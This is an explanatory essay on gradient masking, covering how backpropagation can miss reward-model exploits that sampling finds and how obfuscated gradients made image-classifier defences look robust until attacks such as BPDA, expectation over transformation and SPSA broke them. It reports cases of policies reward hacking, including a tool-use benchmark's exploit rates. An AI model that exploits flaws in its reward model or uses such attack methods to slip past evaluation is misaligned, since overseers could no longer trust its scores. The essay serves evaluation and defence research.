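# Gradient masking as a false sign that a reward model resists exploitation

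## Two ways to optimise a policy against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning and related methods train a model, called the policy, by rewarding the outputs its designers want. For many tasks nobody can write that reward as a formula, since no short program measures whether an answer is helpful or an image pleasing. Developers therefore often train a second network, the reward model, on human judgements and use its score as the reward. An exploit is an output that the reward model scores highly although it is poor by the standard the designers intended.

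Suppose that a developer trains a policy by backpropagation through a reward model. The procedure computes how the score would change with each small change in the output, and passes that derivative back to the policy's parameters. The average score rises, and the developer finds no significant exploits among the outputs. The reward model may have no exploits within the policy's reach, or it may have exploits that its gradients do not lead the policy towards. Researchers who attack image classifiers call the second possibility gradient masking, meaning that a model's gradients do not help to find bad inputs that exist. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no study that set out to test for gradient masking in reward models under that name. The evidence comes from experiments that researchers ran for other purposes, and applying it to this question is an inference.

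### Reward models and reward hacking

Most reward models learn from comparisons. In the usual procedure, described in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), an initial policy writes pairs of responses to each prompt, and human annotators pick the better one of each pair. The reward model then learns to predict their choices using the Bradley-Terry model of preference, in which the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. If the scores are equal, the model predicts an even split. If A leads by one point, it predicts that 73% of annotators will choose A, and if A leads by three points, 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the probability it assigns to the annotators' actual choices.

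These comparisons constrain the scores only around the responses the annotators saw. During training, a policy drifts from the initial policy and can produce outputs in regions where the reward model had no data. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, call this overoptimisation, in which the tuned model produces samples that are unlike the training data and score well but have low genuine reward.

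The broader term is reward hacking, which *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines as a policy improving a measured objective by exploiting omissions or artefacts instead of improving the intended outcome. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that an imperfect proxy breaks down under strong optimisation pressure. Reward hacking can also occur without a learned reward. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a tool-use benchmark in which the language model DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a sibling with additional reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the comparison as only suggestive, because such rates depend heavily on the tasks and the set-up.

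Because training pushes a policy towards high scores, some theorists treat the policy as a tester of the reward model. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) builds a training scheme on this idea. In each round, one player fits the reward model to all the human feedback so far, and a policy acts as the adversary that finds the biggest exploit. People then judge the adversary's outputs, and their judgements become feedback for the next round. The scheme is only as good as the adversary's search, which depends on how the policy receives its gradient.

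### The pathwise and the score-function estimator

A one-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the policy produce a single number x = m + s·e, where e is standard Gaussian noise, m is the trainable parameter, and s, the width of the policy's spread, is fixed. Let r(x) be the reward model's score. Training adjusts m to maximise the average score J(m) = E[r(x)], where E is the average over the noise, so it needs the derivative dJ/dm. For a large network, we can't compute this average exactly, so training estimates the derivative from a batch of samples in one of two standard ways.

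The pathwise gradient holds the noise fixed and follows each sample as m moves. Written as an integral over the noise, with φ for the standard Gaussian density, the average score is

J(m) = ∫ r(m + s·e) φ(e) de.

Only r depends on m in this expression. Since x moves one for one with m, differentiating inside the integral gives

dJ/dm = ∫ r′(m + s·e) φ(e) de = E[r′(x)].

The estimate is the average slope of the reward at the sampled outputs.

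The score-function gradient holds the outputs fixed and follows their probabilities. With p(x; m) for the density of x under the policy,

J(m) = ∫ r(x) p(x; m) dx,

and now only p depends on m. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, which turns the integral back into an average over the policy's own samples:

dJ/dm = E[r(x) · d log p(x; m)/dm].

For the Gaussian policy, log p is −(x − m)²/(2s²) plus a constant, so its derivative with respect to m is (x − m)/s², and

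dJ/dm = E[r(x)(x − m)/s²].

Statisticians call the derivative of log p the "score", hence the name; this is unrelated to the score that the reward model assigns. The factor (x − m)/s² averages to zero, so subtracting any constant baseline from r(x) doesn't change the estimate on average, and a good baseline makes it less noisy.

The pathwise estimate requires the reward model's derivative at every sampled output and a differentiable path from the policy's parameters to that output. The score-function estimate requires only the value of r at the samples and the policy's own probabilities, so r can be a black box. A pathwise update pushes every sample uphill on the reward surface, whether it scored well or badly. A score-function update makes the samples that scored above the baseline more probable and the rest less probable, and it contains no information about how a slight change to any sample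 would have affected its reward.

For a smooth reward the two averages are equal, as integration by parts shows. Suppose instead that r jumps by a height h at some point t. Integration by parts then leaves an additional term:

dJ/dm = E[r′(x)] + h · p(t; m).

The score-function average includes the jump term, but the pathwise average omits it, because no sample falls exactly on the jump and the derivative at any sample is the slope to one side of it. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such estimators, therefore rules out the pathwise gradient for discontinuous cost functions. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) proves, for control problems, that the score-function estimate stays correct on average when the objective has jumps, while the pathwise estimate needs continuity.

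Trainers still use pathwise gradients because they can require far fewer queries to the reward model than score-function gradients. This applies when the reward is smooth and the output is large, as with an image. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* gives a bound on the variance of the pathwise estimate that depends on the steepest slope of the cost function, not on the number of dimensions. The variance of the score-function estimate tends to grow with the number of dimensions, because every part of the output adds noise whether or not it affected the score.

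*Generative Diffusion Modeling* (Ding and Jin, 2024) makes this distinction for the reward-based training of diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step. Some methods multiply the reward's gradient by the derivative of the generated image with respect to the parameters. Others multiply the reward's value by the derivative of the log-probability. Language models mostly don't allow this choice, because text consists of discrete tokens. A token can't change by a small amount, so a derivative can't pass through it. The score-function estimate works for both discrete and continuous outputs, but the pathwise estimate needs a continuous stand-in for the tokens. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) is part of the work on such stand-ins.

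### Methods that use only scores

REINFORCE, the simplest score-function algorithm, applies the formula above directly. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes training more stable. As Uehara and colleagues describe it, each round draws a batch of outputs from the current policy and then updates the parameters several times on that batch. For each output, PPO computes the ratio of its probability under the new parameters to its probability under the old ones. It multiplies this ratio by the reward and clips the ratio to a narrow band around 1, so that moving the policy far in one round brings no extra gain. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) draws several outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. An output then counts as good if it scored above the group's mean. Both PPO and GRPO can train against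 a reward model without differentiating it.

Two other methods don't need gradients. Best-of-n selection draws n outputs from a fixed policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Edit search starts from one output, tries small changes such as replacing a word, and keeps a change if the score goes up. Neither method has to alter the policy, so a developer can use either on a finished model to probe its reward model.

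Uehara and colleagues compare PPO with backpropagation for diffusion models and find the trade-off that the formulas suggest. Backpropagation trains much faster but uses more memory and requires a differentiable reward. If the true reward comes from something like a physical simulation, the trainer must first fit a differentiable network to it, even when accurate feedback is available. The gradient then comes from the fitted network and reflects any flaws in the fit.

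### An exploit behind a threshold

Suppose the reward is 1 if x exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise, and every x above 2 is an exploit. For example, x might measure how much padding an answer contains, with the reward model giving full marks to any answer padded beyond a certain amount. The policy starts at m = 0 with s = 1.

The slope of this reward is zero on both sides of the threshold, so every sample, except with probability zero, returns a pathwise gradient of exactly zero, and a larger batch doesn't help. The true gradient comes entirely from the jump and equals its height, 1, times the policy's density at 2, which is 0.054. The score-function estimate has that value on average. Suh and colleagues use the same step function as their basic counterexample and point out that the pathwise samples have zero variance because they are all zero. A developer who judged the pathwise estimate by its scatter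 would think it was perfect.

About 2.3% of the policy's samples already exceed the exploit's threshold of 2, so best-of-100 selection finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. GRPO with groups of eight gets no information from the 83% of groups in which every output scores zero. When a group contains a single exploit, that output's reward is about 2.6 standard deviations above the group's mean, so the update strongly raises its probability. Edit search does worse than sampling here if it starts well below the threshold and makes small changes, because the reward is flat there.

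The score-function gradient is noisy at the start of training, when a developer would need roughly 4,400 samples to reduce the standard error to a tenth of the gradient's value. The noise shrinks relative to the gradient as training proceeds. When m reaches 1, about 16% of samples hit the exploit and the gradient has grown to 0.24.

The example is closer to the developer's situation if the reward also contains a legitimate term, −0.05x², which is highest at x = 0, where the good outputs are. Pathwise training now follows the slope of this term to m = 0, where the policy settles with 2.3% of its outputs above the threshold and a training curve that looks healthy. Score-function training on the same reward, starting from m = 0, has an initial gradient of 0.054 towards the exploit. The mean rises until the legitimate penalty balances the gradient from the jump, at about m = 2.8, where about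 80% of outputs are exploits.

Real reward models are neural networks and usually continuous, so a perfect step is an idealisation. Suppose we replace the step in the bare threshold example with a steep sigmoid, r(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−50(x − 2))), which climbs from below 1% to above 99% between x = 1.9 and x = 2.1. The pathwise estimate is now correct on average, at 0.054. But only about 1.1% of samples fall inside that narrow band, and they supply nearly 99% of the average, with slopes of up to 12.5. Half of all batches of 64 contain none of these samples, and in those batches both the estimate and its measured scatter are close to zero.

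Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". Their simplest illustration is a random number that equals 1/β with a small probability β and zero otherwise, so its expected value is 1 for any β. When β is 0.01, a batch of 20 draws is all zeros 82% of the time, and the observed variance is then zero even though the true variance is 99. For the sigmoid of slope 50, a single pathwise sample has about 3.5 times the variance of a score-function sample. The pathwise variance grows in proportion to the slope, while the score-function variance barely changes.

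Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, show the same effect with a sigmoid and explain how it affects methods that mix the two estimates. These methods usually weight each estimate by the inverse of its measured variance. When a batch misses the edge, the pathwise estimate is wrong but its measured variance is near zero, so it gets nearly all the weight. Their remedy compares the spread of the reward values with the spread of the slopes. If the values vary considerably while the slopes hardly vary, something steep lies between the samples, and the method falls back on the score-function estimate. In the threshold example, the check detects the problem as soon as a batch contains one sample above 2, but not if all the samples score zero.

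It is less clear how much this matters outside toy problems. Suh and colleagues trained controllers in simulated physics, where contact and friction create edges. The pathwise gradient did better when they modelled the contact between two blocks as a soft spring, but the score-function gradient did better when the spring was a hundred times stiffer. In a task where a paddle had to return balls to a target, the policy trained on pathwise gradients still missed many balls, while the one trained on score-function gradients learned to return them from varied starting positions. Suh and colleagues conclude that the two estimators can settle in different optima, as in the padded-answer example, as well as differ in speed. Onoda and colleagues then asked whether such bias was the main obstacle in standard robotics tasks. They found that carefully controlling variance was enough for strong results,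 without detecting edges, and that empirical bias appeared to play a minimal role. Both results concern simulators, whose edges come from known physics, so they do not settle how often a reward model learned from human preferences has edges of this kind, or whether its exploits lie behind them.

If the threshold moves from 2 to 6, sampling fails too. The chance that a sample exceeds 6 is about one in a billion. The score-function gradient is still correct on average, at about 6 in a billion, but any batch of practical size contains only zero rewards and gives an estimate of zero. Best-of-100 finds the exploit about once in ten million attempts, and a developer would need some 700 million samples for an even chance of seeing it once. The pathwise method also fails with the steep sigmoid, whose slope at x = 0 is on the order of 10^(−129), which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

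The pathwise gradient regains its advantage when the edge is gentle. If the threshold stays at 6 but the sigmoid has a slope of 1 instead of 50, the reward at x = 0 is only 0.25%, but it rises steadily with x. Both estimators are then unbiased, with a mean of about 0.004. A pathwise sample has roughly a seventh of the variance of a score-function sample, so backpropagation follows the increase in reward towards an exploit that no sample has come near. The advantage should widen in many dimensions, for the reason given in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*. Backpropagation also finds exploits in practice. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator this way, and it collapsed to producing very similar high-scoring pictures.

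A penalty can also hide an exploit from every method at once. Trainers commonly subtract a term from the reward that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, weighted by a coefficient α. Uehara and colleagues show that the best possible policy under such a penalty multiplies the starting probability of each output by e^(r/α) and rescales. With the step at 2, this policy raises the share of exploits from 2.3% to only about 6% when α = 1, but to 99.8% when α = 0.1. With the step at 6 and α = 0.1, the share is only about one in 46,000, so even a flawless optimiser would produce a policy that looks free of exploits.

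*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* holds that a policy will "inevitably find and exploit inaccuracies" in a reward model. The threshold example suggests that this depends on the training method. Backpropagation misses an exploit when no usable slope in the reward model leads to it from the policy's samples, which can happen even if the policy already produces the exploit occasionally. Sampling and score-function training miss an exploit when the policy almost never produces it, even if the reward model slopes smoothly towards it. The developer's clean training run therefore rules out only the exploits that the reward model's slopes would have revealed. With a threshold at 2, drawing a hundred outputs from the finished policy and reading the highest-scoring one would expose the flaw nine times in ten.

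## How masked gradients made image-classifier defences look robust

The same ambiguity arose earlier in image classification. From the mid-2010s, researchers published defences meant to stop small, deliberate changes to an image from fooling a classifier, and they tested many of these defences with attacks that followed the classifier's gradients. When other researchers attacked some of the defences in other ways, most failed.

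### Adversarial examples and gradient attacks

An adversarial example is an image that a classifier labels wrongly although it looks almost identical to one with a clear correct label. It is the classifier's counterpart of a reward-model exploit, since the network and a person judge it differently. Researchers usually define "almost identical" as no pixel changing by more than a limit ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8 of the 256 brightness levels, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A classifier's accuracy under attack measures its robustness, but this is only an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack might fool the classifier on more images.

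Most attacks use backpropagation. The classifier's loss L(x) measures how badly it predicts the correct label of image x, and the derivative of L with respect to each pixel shows which way to change that pixel to make the prediction worse. The fast gradient sign method does this once, moving every pixel by the full ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

This works if the loss is close to a straight line over the whole distance. Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on that assumption, because it takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

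x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t))).

Π moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. PGD uses the same kind of derivative as pathwise training.

### Masking before it had a taxonomy

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. One example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. Its output changes only in jumps, so it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. But images that fool a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

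Papernot and colleagues got round masking by training a substitute network to imitate the labels the target model gave to images they sent it, then computing adversarial examples from the substitute's gradients. One target had been trained on one-step attacks with a perturbation of 0.15. Attacks of size 0.4 succeeded 43% of the time when computed from the target's own gradients and 71% of the time when computed from the substitute's. When the training perturbation was 0.3, the order reversed, with 30% success for the target's own gradients and 10% for the substitute's. They concluded that training against very small perturbations only flattens the loss around the training images, while training against larger ones gives real protection. Attacks computed on a substitute also defeated defensive distillation, a training method that shrinks a network's gradients near its training images.

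A network can also learn to mask its gradients, as Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. They tested a classifier of ImageNet photographs trained on one-step attacks. It mislabelled 22.0% of unaltered images, and a one-step attack using its own gradients raised that error only to 26.6%. The same architecture without this training had an error of 69.6% under such an attack. But perturbations computed on a different, undefended network raised the trained classifier's error to 36.3%, and moving each image a small random distance before using the classifier's gradient raised it to 64.8%. The attack with the random step caused more errors than one with two ordinary gradient steps, which reached 58.3%, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the gradients at the original images were worse than random directions for finding adversarial examples.

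These gradients were larger on average than those in the undefended network (0.17 against 0.10), so checking for vanishing gradients would not have revealed the problem, which was that they pointed the wrong way. The cosine similarity between the one-step perturbation and the perturbation from a multi-step attack, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

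The training procedure explains why. At each update it computes a perturbed image from the network's current gradient and penalises the network for mislabelling that image. The network can lower this penalty either by becoming robust or by bending its loss surface sharply near each training image, so that the gradient there leads to a harmless perturbation. Perturbations from the trained network were weak even against other classifiers. They caused an error rate of 31.1% in a separate undefended network, compared with 39.2% for perturbations from the version trained without this procedure. Tramèr and colleagues compared this to reward hacking.

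To address this, they took some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained can't influence. This cut the error under the worst transferred attack from 40.8% to about 34%, though multi-step attacks using the network's own gradients still succeeded. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) describes existing one-step methods as still settling into the same kind of false solution, and adds penalties to the training loss to prevent it.

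Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained against PGD instead. Their method, the standard form of adversarial training, solves a problem with two parts:

minimise over θ: E[ max over δ within the limit of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where θ stands for the network's parameters, δ for the perturbation and y for the correct label. PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the resulting images handles the outer minimum. On CIFAR-10 the network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at the 8-level limit. Networks trained on one-step attacks at large limits had no robustness to PGD at all.

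This approach depends on PGD coming close to the true maximum loss. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that such attacks might miss isolated points with a much higher loss. A reward-model exploit behind a threshold is such a point, so gradient attacks could miss it too.

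### The ICLR 2018 case study

By early 2018, designers of defences routinely tested them with iterative attacks, and several new defences appeared to survive. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defence papers accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine reported robustness to white-box attackers, who have full access to the network, but gave no mathematical guarantee of it. Seven of the defences relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker.

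Tramèr's classifier had learned to mask its gradients, whereas in these seven defences the masking resulted from the system's design. Athalye and colleagues called this special case of masking "obfuscated gradients". They found three causes and a way to get around each.

The first cause is a component with no usable derivative, which produces shattered gradients. Suppose a defence passes each image through a cleaning step g before classifying it with a network f. If g rounds pixels to a few brightness levels, its slope is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation through f(g(x)) multiplies the gradient by that slope and returns zero, although a large enough change to x can still change the classifier's output.

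The attacker can keep g and replace only its derivative. The attacker computes z = g(x) exactly, runs the classifier on z, and computes the derivative of the loss with respect to z. Because g(x) is close to x, the attacker treats the derivative of g as 1 and uses the result as the gradient for x. The attacker then takes a small step and repeats the process. Athalye and colleagues call the general method backward pass differentiable approximation. It works for any non-differentiable layer that has a similar, differentiable stand-in. The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out. Using the stand-in in the forward pass too, so that the attacker optimises against a different network from the real one, worked much worse or failed completely.

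Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which of several thresholds the value exceeds. With ten thresholds, a value of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit is a step function of the pixel, like the threshold reward in the padded-answer example, so its slope is zero. The designers built an attack that worked on the encoded digits, trained the network against it, and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the 0.031 limit. For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each step with the ramp min(max(v − k/l, 0), 1), where v is the pixel value, l the number of thresholds and k the position of the digit. Accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoded network had trained only against the designers' weaker attack, so it had never learned to resist a strong one. Without adversarial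 training, accuracy with the encoding fell from the 50% the designers reported to 0%.

The second cause is randomness in the defence. If a defence changes the image at random before classifying it, a gradient from one random draw is for a classifier that will have changed slightly by the next evaluation. Athalye and colleagues used expectation over transformation, which attacks the average output E[f(t(x))] over the random transformations t. The gradient of that average equals the average of the gradients, so at each step the attacker draws several transformations, backpropagates through each, averages the gradients and moves the image in that direction.

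One defence resized each 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 330 pixels and padded it with zeros to 331 pixels at a random position, giving about 12,500 possible patterns. The designers tested it with an attack optimised against a small fixed set of patterns, which overfitted to those patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible", but the average over all patterns can be estimated from a few draws per step. An attack that did this reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten.

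The third cause is depth. Some defences clean an image by running an optimisation loop, and backpropagating through the loop is like backpropagating through a very deep network, because each step multiplies the gradient by another factor. If each step scales the gradient by 0.9, a hundred steps leave 0.003% of it. If each scales it by 1.1, the gradient grows almost 14,000-fold. Athalye and colleagues avoid differentiating through the loop by a change of variables. They look for a differentiable function h whose outputs the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then search over z. The attacker then needs only the derivative of the classifier's output f(h(z)), which passes through h once.

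Athalye and colleagues designed this attack for Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the nearest one that an image generator can produce. Here h is the generator, and the attack found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs. The defence's search for the nearest image was imperfect and often mapped those examples to different images, so the attack failed against the actual system. Using a stand-in for that search on the backward pass then reduced accuracy to 55%, so they counted Defense-GAN as only partly broken.

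PixelDefend also uses a loop, which moves each image towards the most probable nearby image according to a generative model before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and set aside attacks through the whole system because the gradients would vanish and the attacks would require too much computation. Athalye and colleagues replaced the loop with an approximation on the backward pass and reduced accuracy to 9%.

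The table gives their results for all nine. The perturbation limits differ between rows, so the last column can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Data | Cause of the poor gradients | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | no usable derivative | 0% |
| Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | no usable derivative | 5% |
| Image transformations such as JPEG compression | ImageNet | no usable derivative | 0% |
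| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | randomness | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | randomness | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | long computation | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST (handwritten digits) | long computation | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

The figures for thermometer encoding, image transformations and PixelDefend are for each defence without adversarial training. The detector is a special case because its designers did not propose it as a defence, and adversarial examples made without any knowledge of it fooled it.

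Athalye and colleagues found no sign that adversarial training obfuscated gradients, and their attacks did not push its accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed. PGD fooled the network on more than half of the images, so the gradients were good enough to find many adversarial examples, which made the remaining accuracy more believable. The accuracy of cascade adversarial training, a related method, also did not fall below its paper's claim, which was much weaker.

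### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five kinds of behaviour that suggest masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack with full access should be the stronger, so if it loses, its search has probably stuck at a local optimum. In Tramèr's experiment, a single step after a random move beat two ordinary steps.
- Black-box attacks, made without access to the network's internals, beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. The designers of thermometer encoding had this evidence in their own paper, where examples transferred from another network left 67% accuracy and their white-box attack left 80%.
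- An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images. With unlimited changes an attacker can turn any image into another, so success should reach 100%. The designers' unlimited attack on Defense-GAN succeeded on at most 30% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack does not. They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the limit. Best-of-100 selection exposes the padded-answer exploit in the same way.
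- A larger limit does not increase the attack's success. Every perturbation allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one.

They caution that these signs may not cover every case. Applying the signs to reward models takes some care, because there is usually no fixed limit on how far a policy's outputs may move.

They also recommend testing a defence with an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. Different attacks may fail on different images, so evaluators should count an image as secure only if every attack on it failed. Averaging each attack's success separately hides how many images were broken by at least one attack.

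### Attacks that don't need gradients

In the same month as the ICLR case study, DeepMind researchers reached similar conclusions by a different route. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the gap between real and apparent robustness a formula. Let L(θ) be the network's average loss on the worst possible perturbation of each image, and L̂(θ, f) its average loss on the perturbations that a particular attack f finds. Then

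obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

A network is highly obscure to an attack if the attack misses many of its adversarial examples. Nobody can compute obscurity exactly, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. Uesato and colleagues recommend asking in advance whether the evaluation would detect adversarial examples if there were any. A developer can also ask whether a clean training run would have revealed exploitation of the reward model if there had been any.

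Their attack was SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an old method for optimising noisy functions. At each step it evaluates the loss at x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small fixed distance and v is a random vector whose entries are each +1 or −1. The difference between the two values, divided by 2δ and multiplied by v, gives a rough estimate of the gradient. SPSA averages many such estimates, moves the image and brings it back within the limit. Because it compares points a finite distance apart, it can detect jumps that a derivative misses. In the threshold example, with the jump at 2 and δ = 1, SPSA at x = 1.5 compares a reward of 1 at 2.5 with a reward of 0 at 0.5 and estimates a slope of 0.5. At x = 0 the rewards at 1 and −1 are both 0, so it estimates a slope of zero. It detects the jump only from within a distance of δ.

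PixelDefend kept 75% accuracy under a transferred one-step attack but only 10% under SPSA. Athalye and colleagues had reduced it to 9% by approximating the gradient. The implementations differed, but the close agreement between two unrelated attacks is stronger evidence of PixelDefend's weakness than either result alone. JPEG compression kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet under transferred attacks and 0% under SPSA.

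Some of these defences had usable gradients but had faced only weak attacks. One cleaned images with a neural network and had won a competition against more than 100 attacks made without knowledge of the defence. Its designers also tested it with examples transferred from the undefended classifier, which left it with 75% accuracy. That attack didn't use the defence's own gradients, although the whole system was differentiable. Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through all of it and reduced accuracy to 0%.

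Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA against an adversarially trained network, in case PGD had missed adversarial examples. The network kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They called this "far from conclusive", but masked gradients should have made PGD do much worse than SPSA. Where gradients work, SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient attacks. PixelDefend was also slow to evaluate, and they warned that a longer search might find more adversarial examples against it.

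Masking can also distort robustness measures that involve no attack. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) examines CLEVER, a score that uses a network's gradients to estimate the smallest perturbation that would fool it. When a staircase function or numerical error makes the gradients uninformative, the score overstates that size, so it does not give a true lower limit.

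### Cases since 2018

New defences continued to fail in familiar ways. A recent one, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax. For each class, CrossMax rescales the layers' scores by subtracting maxima and then keeps the third-highest, so that one badly fooled layer can't decide the outcome. The paper reported tests with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. It also showed that starting from a blank image and following the gradient towards "cat" produced cat-like features, which suggested that the gradients were informative.

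Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking. They began with two existing checks. First, they plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes, which shrank when they fixed or averaged out the random noise. Second, they retrained the final layer so that every image was sure to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack. It found only 60% of these planted examples, so it was too weak to show that a network without them was robust.

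Their own attack removed the causes of masking one after another. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under a long PGD attack. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, optimised the perturbation against that altered network, and applied it to the original, which lowered accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging the gradient over the random noise lowered it to 27.5%, and more steps, more averaging and a different loss function lowered it to 11.3%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 47.9% to 13.8%. These figures come from 100 test images, but the gap is much too large for sampling error to explain.

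Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust networks often have recognisable gradients, but that such gradients don't show a network is robust. Their first results overstated their attack's success because a bug allowed perturbations ten times larger than the limit. One of the defence's designers found the bug, and the researchers now save the perturbed images to disk and check them with a separate program.

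Gradient masking can occur without a defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes attacks on networks that read images of ballots. After ordinary training, two of the networks had gradients of exactly zero because they were too confident. The gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the network's final scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. If limited numerical precision rounds the predicted probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, the difference is zero for every correctly classified image. Changing the loss function made the attack work again. On another network, attack success did not rise steadily with the perturbation limit, which is one of the five warning signs. Nobody had tried to make these networks robust, and the same is usually true of reward models.

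*Keep It Real* (2025) studies defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. When the researchers replaced the gradient of one compression model, Hyperprior, with random noise, the attack worked about as well as before. The gradient was therefore contributing almost nothing to the attack, and they attributed Hyperprior's apparent robustness to masking. Compression models that produce more realistic images also showed some masking, but no more than the less realistic ones, so masking did not explain their additional robustness. The noise test only requires running the same attack with and without the model's gradient.

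No general test has replaced this case-by-case work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic and random defences, models that handle several kinds of data, and AI agents. It lists gradient masking as a still-evolving problem and reports recent cases in which defences based on diffusion models produced incorrect gradients.

Researchers also use the warning signs to argue that masking is absent. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which attacks an object detector, makes this argument by citing the extreme effects of attacks that used the detector's own gradients and the near-total failure of transferred attacks. The strong effects show that the gradients carry information. The failure of transferred attacks is weaker evidence, because the image-cleaning network that Uesato and colleagues broke also resisted transferred attacks, yet had 0% accuracy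 under a direct attack. *Fluently Lying* leaves attacks that query the detector without gradients to future work.

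## What it means for a reward model to resist exploitation

Most of the failed classifier defences came with specific, testable claims, such as a given accuracy against perturbations up to a given size. Athalye and colleagues recommend that every defence paper make such a claim and state what the attacker is assumed to know. A claim that a reward model resists exploitation needs at least as much detail. It must also specify which outputs it covers, because a policy's outputs have no fixed limit like ε.

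### Why an unqualified claim is almost always false

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when optimising a stand-in for the true reward could make things worse. Let Π be a set of policies and J a policy's average total reward. The two rewards are hackable on Π if it contains policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

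The measured and real rewards are unhackable on a set of policies Π if Π contains no pair of policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ raises the measured reward and lowers the real one.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 but rewards the robot only for the attic and the bedroom. This reward is unhackable if the robot must either always clean a room or never clean it, but not if the robot may also choose at random. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic every other day is worth 1.5 to the owner and earns a reward of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, is worth 0.6 and earns 0.6. The second policy earns more reward but is worth less to the owner, although neither the owner's values nor the reward function has changed.

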